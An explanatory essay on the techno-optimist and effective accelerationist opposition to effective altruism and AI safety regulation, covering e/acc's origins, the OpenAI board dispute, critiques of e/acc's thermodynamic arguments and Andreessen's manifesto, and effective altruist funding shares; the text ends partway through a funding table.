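# Techno-optimist and accelerationist opposition to effective altruism and AI safety regulation

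## Who the critics are and what they oppose

The techno-optimist and accelerationist critics of effective altruism are a loose group of technologists, investors, economists and writers. They want companies to develop artificial intelligence faster, and governments to regulate it less, than people worried about its dangers would like. Most of them took up the cause after 2022. They agree on the direction of policy but on little else. Some hope machine minds will spread across the galaxy, while others have made calculations about medical progress and think too many people will die if AI is delayed.

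Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They compare causes before choosing one, asking how many people a problem harms, how badly, and what extra money or work would change. They give a stranger's child abroad the same weight as a neighbour's. These principles are not specific to AI, and many effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming.

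The link to AI runs largely through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral consideration in what we do now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For a longtermist the loss includes everyone who would otherwise have lived, so even a small probability of it outweighs a great deal. (One can fear AI without being a longtermist. It is enough to expect the catastrophe within the lifetime of people now alive.)

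AI safety is research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. People in the field distinguish it from work on capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or surpass people at any intellectual task.

Concern about AI risk was a niche interest for years. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to AI risk in 2005, and to the blogs and forums of the "rationalists", an internet community devoted to clear reasoning. Wealthy founders supported the work without engaging with it very seriously. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing anything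 more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its more than a thousand initial signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Two months later, leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Asparouhova thinks accelerationists were reacting to technologists who worried in public about their own product before it had done demonstrable harm. That seems to explain why the reaction spread in 2023, but it can't fully explain how the reaction started, because the first accelerationist posts came ten months before the letter.

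### How e/acc began

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began online in 2022. Its adherents want technology, and AI above all, to develop as fast as possible with little regulation. It grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter. In an early 2023 conversation (transcript at diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*), Bayeslord, one of its pseudonymous founders, remembered riffing at three or four in the morning in front of five or ten people, perhaps twenty. Another founder, who posted as Beff Jezos, said in the same conversation that the group had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety people, whom they regarded as hall monitors. They decided to troll effective altruism because it was popular, and a third member came up with the name.

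The joke had a worry behind it. Bayeslord had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, and took its remedy (in what Bayeslord admitted was a very loose paraphrase) to be worldwide surveillance under a world government. Meanwhile, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to EA causes, was starting to spend on politics. To Bayeslord, this suggested that people who wanted control might soon have the means to restrict technology. Jezos had a more personal motive. Predictions of doom had left gifted friends of his depressed, and he wanted to spread an optimistic culture instead. These worries are about power and morale rather than how AI systems behave, which is perhaps one reason accelerationists and safety researchers have so often talked past each other.

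Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a manifesto of sorts, followed on 10 July and set out a case for acceleration that starts from thermodynamics. The founders spelled out little of the doctrine beyond its principles. Bayeslord explained that they were busy and didn't want to spend time on 50,000-word rebuttals. They noticed only afterwards that a vague doctrine gave critics less to attack.

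Investors' interest turned a Twitter joke into something that newspapers covered. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined the early 2023 conversation and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he wasn't sure he counted as a full member. That year he and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, as did a number of founders. In October Andreessen published his own *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In November hundreds of people danced under banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" at a San Francisco party that Jezos's company, Extropic, had helped pay for. In December *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

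It is hard to say how large e/acc was at the end of 2023, but it looks more like a label that some very rich people had adopted than an organisation. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and went looking for allies, told Dodds that he had found no conferences, meetings or foundations. One adherent had, however, organised a gathering of about 65 people. Asparouhova cautiously reports that an informal Twitter poll of self-described accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

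The movement's members shared a vocabulary for their opponents. A "doomer" is someone who expects catastrophe from AI, and a "decel" (from "decelerationist") is someone who wants to slow it down. Both are insults, and "decel" also covers many people who are not worried about human extinction.

### The OpenAI board dispute

Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI established the image of two hostile camps. A nonprofit board then controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days.

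Some of the directors had ties to EA, and accelerationists immediately saw Altman's firing as an attempt to slow AGI. One young AI entrepreneur announced that evening that the two sides were now at war, and Verdon wrote that nobody would ever trust doomers again. Many people outside e/acc also saw the firing as an attempt to slow AGI, so Altman's return looked like a victory for faster development and gave the accelerationists a burst of momentum.

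Later evidence mostly points to other reasons for Altman's removal. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds a few months later that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors feared Altman was placing himself beyond their supervision. Much fuller testimony came in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that the resulting document was 52 pages long. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, complained that Altman told one colleague one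 thing and the next the opposite. Other witnesses said he resisted oversight, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

Safety was still a concern, though. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that she doubted the board had any real control over the company's commercial arm just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Helen Toner, a fellow director and safety researcher, closely linked the nonprofit's mission to safety in a deposition described in Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, and thought safety had lost ground as the for-profit side grew. Toner had also said publicly in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. In keeping with the accelerationists' version, the remaining directors discussed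 a merger with Anthropic while Altman was out. Anthropic, a rival with a stronger reputation for caution, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

The testimony calls for some caution, because the people who removed Altman have a reason to present their decision as one about honesty rather than ideology. Altman has denied trying to manipulate the board, and a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". But the anonymous account from early 2024 matches what the witnesses swore to two years later, and Murati had no vote to defend. Most likely, the directors acted because they couldn't believe what their chief executive told them, and safety was one of the subjects on which they most wanted to believe him. That would make the dispute one about oversight, and nobody has produced evidence that the board voted on how fast AI should go. Sutskever's change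 of heart had little to do with the speed of AI either. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports his testimony that he backed Altman's return because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

### Five positions under one label

The two-camp picture also misleads because it groups together people who want different things. "Accelerationist" can describe anyone who argues that AI progress should be faster, but at least five positions fall under the term or are closely related to it. Some people who hold these positions reject the principles of EA, while others accept those principles and dispute only what effective altruists conclude about AI.

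**Nick Land's accelerationism.** Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, made accelerationism known well before e/acc existed. He sees capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society, and he treats technology and markets as one process that ought to intensify. He does not promise that people will be better off, and critics read him as expecting the human species to dissolve once machines are clever enough. His position is far from EA, which looks for the best ways to improve human welfare, a goal he does not share.

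**E/acc.** Verdon and Bayeslord borrowed from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they are optimistic about where it leads. They want more energy use, freer markets and more powerful AI, because they believe the universe favours forms of life that capture ever more energy. Their aim is to benefit intelligence in general, and in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they declare "no particular allegiance" to biological life as its carrier.

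Their position on EA is not quite consistent. The *Notes* object only to the movement's "anti-AGI factions", which sounds like a dispute about conclusions, and Bayeslord has insisted that e/acc welcomes work on making AI systems reliable. Elsewhere they go much further. Bayeslord described EA as a manifestation of Protestant guilt and said, in effect, that it was no way to live. Verdon, writing as Jezos, called giving money to charity a waste because a charity doesn't grow as a company does, a remark that Mother Jones reported. If they mean what they say, they reject EA's underlying principle as well as its conclusions. Many people who call themselves e/acc don't go that far. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that e/acc simply means using the wealth from progress to repair the damage that progress does, and he had no interest in the theology.

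Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to both effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc), argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the two are very similar. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would place them about an inch apart, with the study of present harms such as biased algorithms three feet away. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a couple of days during the crisis, as saying that the two movements consist mostly of the same people and differ only on whether humanity's being wiped out is a problem, though that is about as large as a moral difference can be. Torres has a point about EA's longtermist wing, whose members also think about civilisation on a cosmic scale, but the comparison doesn't fit effective altruists who buy mosquito nets.

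**Andreessen's techno-optimism.** Andreessen distinguished himself from accelerationists of the left and right who want to speed things up until they break. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he complains about stagnation. He says rich societies have changed too little since the 1970s, so people have missed out on gains in welfare and politics has soured into a fight over fixed shares. He wants faster technology and growth across the board, to benefit people. Verdon told him that he had "nailed" e/acc, although Andreessen's statement doesn't mention the will of the universe.

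He shares effective altruists' goal of human welfare but can't stand the ethic of self-sacrifice, which he called, after Nietzsche, slave morality. According to Mother Jones, he also argues that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. If that were true without exception, there would be little point in comparing charities. An effective altruist would want to know what the market does for people who have no money to spend in it, which is an empirical question.

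**Progress studies.** In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a new discipline to study how living standards rise and how to speed that up. According to *The New Atlantis*, the community that formed around the idea and the related "abundance" movement work on obstacles to clean energy, housing and scientific research. They treat AI as one technology among many. Nothing in the programme conflicts with EA's principles, and a person could support all of it while favouring strict rules for the most powerful AI systems. People in progress studies tend to differ from effective altruists in emphasis. They put long-run growth first, while an effective altruist might prioritise a particular disease or risk.

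A smaller number of economists and former EA researchers reject none of EA's principles but want AI in particular to arrive sooner. They argue on cost-benefit grounds that an effective altruist would recognise, weighing the deaths and lost welfare that earlier AI would prevent against the chance of disaster. They conclude either that the benefits outweigh the risk or that slowing down would do little to reduce it.

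Matthew Barnett is the clearest example. He worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI and has taken money from funders concerned with AI safety. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to speed up the automation of work. He believes the benefits of faster AI to people alive today outweigh the added risk. He still calls himself an effective altruist because, he says, he uses evidence and reason to try to improve the world, ranks problems by their scale, and refuses to give less weight to foreigners or animals. One campaigner for a pause in AI development called him a sellout and a traitor.

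Other effective altruists then argued over whether this was fair, and the argument mixed two complaints. The first was that Barnett had broken faith with the people who had funded his earlier research. He answered that no charitable money had gone into the company and that he did not plan to make meaningful use of the earlier data or tools, but at least one critic found this too vague to settle the matter. The second complaint, that nobody could favour acceleration and remain an effective altruist, was less persuasive. Several people who thought Barnett was wrong about AI still accepted his description of himself as one, and one pointed out that he had not switched sides, since he had been arguing openly against a slowdown for two and a half years.

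This distinction determines which arguments could answer each critic. Barnett's case rests on estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how much a slower pace would reduce that likelihood, and how many people would die during the delay. Better estimates could in principle change his mind, or his critics'. No such estimate would persuade someone who agrees with Verdon that intelligence should spread whether or not humans are there to enjoy it.

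## The founding texts: thermodynamics, markets and growth

Verdon and Bayeslord liked the idea of intelligence spreading through the galaxy and thought physics provided a reason to pursue it. Fifteen months later, Andreessen argued from economic history for much the same policy, though he wanted it for a different reason.

### The argument of the *Notes*

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a list of a few dozen bullet points, which the authors admit they put together quickly. It leans on two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still drive something, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that can't, such as lukewarm air. In order, the argument runs:

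1. Matter with energy flowing through it rearranges itself to capture more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls the process dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are instances of this. Organisms capture energy to copy themselves, intelligence helps them find more of it, and markets steer resources towards the firms and institutions ("meta-organisms") that are most useful to civilisation.
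4. A population adapts faster the more its members differ in fitness. This is Fisher's theorem.
5. Regulation, like other control from the top, suppresses such differences and so slows adaptation.
6. People should therefore speed the process up, with no special loyalty to biological life.

Verdon and Bayeslord also say that people need not fear a universe full of clever machines that feel nothing, because such "zombies" would lose out to conscious rivals.

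### What England's physics shows

England asked which of two arrangements a collection of particles will probably end up in when its surroundings stay at a steady temperature and an outside force that varies over time, such as light or shaking, drives it. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks compared the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards, and found that the ratio depends exponentially on the heat released along the way. For example, when friction stops a billiard ball, the cloth warms very slightly, but that heat will practically never send the ball back the way it came.

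For a starting state A and two possible outcomes B and C, the three physicists derived, with some simplifying assumptions,

ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] ≈ Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that would look like the outcome, so disorder makes an outcome likelier. R is the probability of slipping back to A in the same time, which is higher for outcomes with few barriers in the way. Ψ is the average heat released while the outcome forms, divided by the temperature. Φ is a penalty for unreliability, and grows when the heat released varies a lot from one run to the next.

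So "exponentially" has a real basis. If B and C are otherwise equal and forming B releases ten more units of heat, B is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. But outcomes are rarely otherwise equal, and Perunov and colleagues say that their equation does not predict that the outcome with the highest average dissipation will be the most likely, because Φ can rise along with Ψ. They illustrate this with a single hopping particle. In one set-up, the particle drifts in the direction in which its hops release heat. In another, two routes lead to the same place, the average heat released is zero, and the hop becomes rarer as the heat varies more. They also point out that much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycles that return the system to where it started.

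A subtler difficulty, which matters more for e/acc, is that Ψ measures the heat released on the way to an arrangement, not how much energy the arrangement will capture once it exists. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, describes a simulated chemical mixture in which England and two colleagues found that a history of high work absorption had led to states that were worse at absorbing work than the ones before them. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and reports a referee's objection to it. The mathematics shows that a path which absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal. E/acc needs the further claim that the path is more likely than a completely different one from the same starting point, which doesn't follow.

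Some physicists have proposed a stronger principle that would suit e/acc better. It holds that, far from equilibrium, the structure that stabilises is the one that produces the most entropy. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) defends this as a principle for the origin and evolution of life. *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems* (2017) demonstrates it for one simple chemical system with two stable states. According to the same paper, however, nobody had proved the general principle, and a rival principle of *minimum* entropy production exists. Climate science has given the maximum principle a harder test. According to *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021), most of the entropy that the Earth produces comes from vertical flows, and applying the principle to those flows often gives unphysical answers.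 The principle is an interesting conjecture that works in some cases, but it is a weak basis for a philosophy of history.

Even the modest version is hard to apply at the scale Verdon and Bayeslord want. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, is the most careful critique. Its author finds no mistake in England's derivation and objects only to how e/acc uses it. England assumes an outside force that keeps supplying usable energy. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no such source that we know of, so premise 2 falls outside the theory. Even on Earth, the theory predicts very little. Energy arrives as sunlight and leaves as heat, whether it passes through a forest or just warms the rocks. Forests are darker than deserts and so absorb somewhat more light, but nobody would have predicted forests from that difference.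 Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives about the same total amount of solar energy, yet nothing lives there. With or without the equation, you have to study a planet's chemistry to know whether it will develop life.

If entropy were the measure of success, black holes would rank above living things. In the observable universe, the cosmic horizon has 44 orders of magnitude more entropy than the stars, and supermassive black holes have the second most. The post's author calculates that throwing a bacterial colony's nutrients into any realistic black hole would produce more entropy than letting the bacteria multiply on them for any number of generations.

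E/acc has a decent reply, which is that some stores of free energy stay locked up until a complex system releases them. Splitting uranium on an industrial scale took physicists and engineers, and no forest would ever have done it. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) makes the general point that physics favours unlikely-looking structures when they open a channel to energy that would otherwise remain out of reach. The same paper offers support for the claim about intelligence, since a physical system that wastes as little energy as possible has to predict its surroundings. Both arguments are conditional. The second requires that complex systems already exist and that the environment pushes them towards efficiency. An efficient system also turns less energy into waste heat for the same result, which fits poorly with the claim that the universe favours more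 entropy.

The argument about capitalism has the same ambiguity. Verdon and Bayeslord begin with matter that captures "energy and utility" and end with civilisations that convert free energy into utility, as though energy use and usefulness were the same quantity. But a firm can prosper by reducing energy use, as one that sells LED bulbs does by giving its customers the same light for less electricity. England's equations do not describe firms. Markets do steer resources towards things people will pay for, and calling that a form of intelligence is a reasonable metaphor. Hayek said something similar without using thermodynamics.

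### Variance and regulation

Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist, published his theorem in 1930. In a simple version, a population contains several types, with shares p and growth rates r, and the average growth rate is m. Each type's share changes at the rate p(r − m), so the average changes at the rate Σ p(r − m)r, which is the variance of r. If half of all firms grow at 10 per cent a year and half don't grow at all, the average starts at 5 per cent and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year as the growing firms' share increases. If every firm grew at 5 per cent, the average would not change.

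This is true, but narrower than premise 4 requires. Fisher's version concerns heritable variation, and biologists argued for decades about what he meant. In 1972 George Price showed that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection itself causes, with the environment treated as fixed. Rivals improve and climates change, so a population's average fitness can fall even when the theorem holds. Fitness here also means only leaving more copies, so bacteria can gain fitness by evolving resistance to antibiotics.

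The theorem also requires a population. When one firm out of thousands tries something stupid and collapses, the others carry on and may learn from it. Humanity has only one civilisation, and if it collapses, there are no others for selection to act on. This seems to be the deepest problem with the variance argument, because the people who worry about AI fear a failure that leaves no survivors to adapt.

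Premise 5 is true of only some regulation. A licensing rule that prescribes one way of doing something reduces variety, but a court that breaks up a monopoly increases it. Verdon and Bayeslord partly recognize this in a footnote, where they imagine an archipelago of "network states", communities with different systems of government that compete for members and money. Some of these communities would presumably regulate AI strictly, and variance would be as good a reason for having them as for having communities with lax rules.

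Verdon and Bayeslord's strongest argument in the *Notes*, which doesn't rely on physics or Fisher, is that officials work with crude models of chaotic systems they can only partly observe. They add that information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole hierarchy. These problems are familiar from Soviet planning. The argument is strong against a regulator who tries to decide what AI should be used for, but much weaker against one who forbids something specific. Governments did not need a model of the whole economy to find out that leaded petrol was poisoning children. The argument also applies to acceleration. If nobody can foresee what an intervention will do to a chaotic system, nobody can foresee that full speed will turn out well either, and at this point the *Notes* asks for "faith" in the process.

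### From what nature favours to what is good

Even if all of those objections were wrong and the physics worked perfectly, premise 6 wouldn't follow, because the first five premises describe what happens and the sixth is about what people should do. A reader commenting on the *Notes* posted a parable about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil, and who spends the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralisation. Similarly, a great many infants used to die of natural causes, and most people think we were right to intervene.

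The opposite complaint is that advocacy is pointless, because if the universe favours acceleration exponentially, people hardly need to promote it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the situation to being thrown out of an aeroplane, when nobody can choose whether to obey gravity. If we can choose to slow down, the natural tendency towards acceleration can't be very strong.

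E/acc can answer both complaints with material from the *Notes*. A tendency is probabilistic. Over long enough times and across many civilisations, those that keep growing and adapting will outlast those that stand still, but any particular civilisation may fail. The "ought" is therefore conditional, and applies to anyone who wants life and intelligence to last: they should find new sources of energy and spread beyond one planet. This is a much better argument because it doesn't derive a value from a fact and it gives advocates a reason to act.

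It also shifts the argument from the will of the universe to the practical question of which policies improve the odds that intelligence will last. Someone who wants intelligence to last should be very wary of a gamble that could end the only civilisation we know of. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), a preprint that uses the same thermodynamic vocabulary, recommends the opposite of e/acc for this reason. It calls the accelerationist path attractive on paper but fragile, because a civilisation running at the limit of the heat its planet can shed has no slack when a large solar flare arrives. The preprint is very speculative, but it illustrates how little thermodynamics determines which policy to choose.

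Verdon and Bayeslord can escape this worry only if a future in which machines replace us still counts as survival, and then a lot depends on whether the machines are conscious. They suppose, without argument, that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence is large and layered enough, and that unconscious intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Perhaps evolution did give us consciousness because it was the shortest route to abilities like ours. But the shortest route for an animal made of neurons needn't be the shortest for a machine made of chips, and companies choose AI systems for what they can do, whether or not they are conscious. Bacteria also thrive without consciousness. Nobody knows how to test for consciousness in a machine, so the *Notes* rest the value of the entire future on a guess.

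The guess might be right, which would be good for the universe, but a conscious machine could be just as dangerous to humans as an unconscious one.

The line about having no allegiance to biology is less eccentric than it sounds. Many effective altruists would agree that a thinking, feeling machine matters as much as a thinking, feeling person, and saying that machine minds could carry on if humans died out is different from wanting humans to die out. Sympathetic readers take e/acc to hold that markets will make AI behave well by default, because killing customers would be unprofitable. On that reading, the disagreement with AI safety researchers is partly about how competitive pressure affects AI systems. This is a factual question that evidence could help answer, but the *Notes* offer no evidence on it.

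### Andreessen's case for growth

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes a fairly conventional argument for growth and hardly mentions thermodynamics. It consists mostly of short declarations that begin "We believe". Andreessen argues that growth makes people better off, and that societies that stop growing turn to fighting over what they have. He identifies three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He argues that markets are the best way to organise technology because buyers and sellers, rather than planners, know what people want. He considers AI a "universal problem solver", so he expects it to raise growth more than anything before it.

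Much of this is ordinary economics. Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, most economists have accepted that adding machines to a given workforce brings smaller and smaller gains, and that lasting growth in income per person must come from better ideas. The long-run connection between income and welfare is also hard to dispute. Andreessen remarks that even a totalitarian government makes its people richer quickly when it lets them produce and trade a little more freely, and China after 1978 is a large-scale example.

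Andreessen's claims are too absolute. He believes everything good is "downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology causes. VentureBeat summed up his creed as the belief that technological progress powered by free markets will invariably make society better. That is slightly unfair, since he does quote the economist Paul Collier's remark that growth is not a cure-all. But the successes he credits to technology, including the Green Revolution, the internet and vaccines, relied on more than free markets. Foundations paid for much of the crop research behind the Green Revolution, the US Defense Department funded the network that became the internet, and public health agencies ran the vaccination campaign that wiped out smallpox. The response to ozone depletion also only partly supports his theory, since chemists found substitutes for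 the gases responsible, but an international treaty made companies use them.

His record of solved problems is also limited because only survivors could have compiled it. Every past problem left people alive to work on it, so the record is good evidence about famine or air pollution but rather weak evidence about a danger that might leave nobody to try again.

He has a cleverer argument for calling market innovation philanthropic. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says that inventors capture about 2 per cent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. Nordhaus's estimate was an average for the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, so it may not hold for a particular invention. If it is about right, it also weakens the case for unaided markets, because a firm that keeps 2 per cent of the gains will invest far too little in research. This is the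 usual economic argument for subsidising research. Similarly, a firm that could cause a global disaster wouldn't bear most of the losses, so it will invest too little in avoiding one.

Andreessen also believes in "embracing variance", and his profession may have shaped this view. A venture capitalist can lose only what he invested, while a single success can repay a hundred failures, so he should like risky bets. The firm's lawyers warn at the end of the manifesto that anyone who invests in its funds may lose the entire amount. Clients accept this because they have other money. As with Fisher's theorem, the fact that variance is good for a portfolio doesn't settle whether it is good for something we have only one of.

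### The enemies list and the charge of murder

The manifesto's most notorious passage lists its enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. He writes that society has suffered a six-decade "demoralization campaign" under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", and he traces many of these ideas to Communism. He never argues that the risk from advanced AI is small. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and his account of where these ideas came from is also doubtful. For instance, he claims that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back from an activity that might do serious harm, even if the proof is incomplete. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, which covered air pollution and much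 else.

Andreessen believes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom a prevented AI would have saved is "a form of murder", a claim 404 Media picked out for its headline. He doesn't give the numbers needed to estimate how many people would die because of a delay. Murder also ordinarily means killing on purpose, and those who want AI slowed are trying to prevent deaths. His charge holds only if failing to save a life is as bad as taking one. By that principle, an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine does something as bad as killing. Hardly any effective altruist would go so far, and it is a strange position for Andreessen to take, since he regards their milder demands as slave morality. The principle would also condemn anyone who rushed out an unsafe AI system that killed people.

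A weaker claim still holds: delay harms people, even if nobody can name them, and anyone who proposes it should explain why that harm is justified. Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. Rich countries burned more coal because they declined to build nuclear plants, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. Considering only the dangers of acting can therefore be deadly. But studying reactors shows only that the fear of nuclear power was exaggerated, not that the next fear will be too.

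Reviewers were mostly hostile to the manifesto, and much of their criticism was about its manner. *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* calls it "a familiar diatribe" and compares it to an extended Twitter thread. Disconnect, which treats techno-optimism as a religion, says the pitch might have worked fifteen years earlier, before the public had lived with the gig economy. These criticisms fairly explain why the manifesto persuaded few outsiders, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

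Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputes Andreessen's claim to be neither. A programme that lists socialism and central planning as enemies does seem political. Andreessen also claims to follow Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which stresses human limits and unavoidable trade-offs, but that seems hard to reconcile with driving intelligence and energy "to infinity". Fortune (2023) objected that the manifesto leaves no room for doubt and is closer to blind faith. It quoted Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and frequent critic of the industry, as saying "I am a techno-optimist, too." This is perhaps the most damaging reply, because the manifesto depends on a choice between loving technology and fearing it, and Marcus rejects that choice. Andreessen says he prizes free discourse and open questions, but according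 to the encyclopaedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel, who had interviewed him earlier that year, published counterarguments.

In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a writer known for her criticism of the cryptocurrency business, argues that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume an immensely powerful AI is close, and that this draws attention away from underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights. Her argument is somewhat persuasive as a description of where attention went in 2023, but it doesn't establish whether such an AI is close. If it is, both camps were right to talk about it. The New Atlantis gave the friendliest verdict, calling accelerationism "an overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, though one can accept that and still think the correction went too far.

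### Whether humans remain the point

Andreessen clearly wanted to be associated with e/acc. He lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints", takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, and shares the view that a market is a form of intelligence. 404 Media noted that he linked to the two founders while they were still anonymous, and found that his language resembled theirs.

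Yet the two texts disagree about what acceleration is for. Andreessen treats growth as a means of improving human life, while the *Notes* treats it as very nearly an end in itself. Verdon and Bayeslord call it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist on a human future, and predict that people will one day see that attitude as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. If our ancestors had been afraid of branching off into new species, they add, we would not be here. Some accelerationists call themselves post-humanists and think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He believes people are the ultimate resource and would like there to be at least 50 billion of them. As Jones (2023) observed, he treats human settlement of other planets as a matter of when, not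 whether. When Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto on their firm's podcast, they talked about quality of life and marginalised communities.

The difference hardly matters as long as machines do what people want. If they stopped, Verdon and Bayeslord could regard the result as another fork in the evolutionary tree, provided the machines were conscious, but by Andreessen's standards it would be a catastrophe. He writes that "all the machines work for us" but gives no reason to think they will keep doing so as they become more capable than their owners. AI safety researchers are mainly trying to find out whether they will, and by his own premises Andreessen should want to know the answer.

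## The claim that AI risk has taken over effective altruism

Many accelerationists don't believe that AI safety researchers are honestly trying to find anything out. In the story they tell, effective altruism began as a way of helping the world's poor, until people obsessed with AI captured it. Those people's rich backers then bought influence in Washington and frightened the public. The story combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

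1. Effective altruists' money and careers have moved from global poverty to AI. Figures would confirm this if AI's share had risen while poverty's had fallen. To show that the poor lost out, the total for poverty would have to fall too, since a share can shrink while the sum grows.
2. Leaders used poverty work to recruit people for AI work. Many recruits changing their minds isn't enough to prove this. Records would have to show leaders planning the change and hiding their own priorities.
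3. A few donors built a network that steers AI policy. Grants and jobs are evidence of access, but steering means that officials made decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The network manufactured the public's distrust of AI. If it did, people should worry about the things the network talks about, and worry more where and when it spent its money.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has spent years tracking who funds work on AI risk. She makes the recruitment claim but rejects the usual version of the takeover claim. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the movement's mission never drifted, because its leaders had cared most about AI from the start. A critic therefore can't comfortably make both the recruitment claim and the takeover claim in full.

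Effective altruists often answer the claim that AI risk has taken over their movement by pointing out that it was among their concerns early on. That is true, but the earlier they were concerned about it, the more reason there is to ask why the public mostly heard about mosquito nets.

### Where the money and the people went

Two organisations handle about 80 per cent of the money that effective altruists track. GiveWell looks for programmes that save or improve lives cheaply in poor countries and recommends them to donors. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants in about a dozen fields, mainly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

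*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives rough estimates of how each divided its money in 2025. "Catastrophic risks" here includes pandemics as well as AI.

| Approximate share of 2025 giving | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | 100% | 0% | 0% |
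| All except Coefficient Giving | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | 40% | 20% | 10% |

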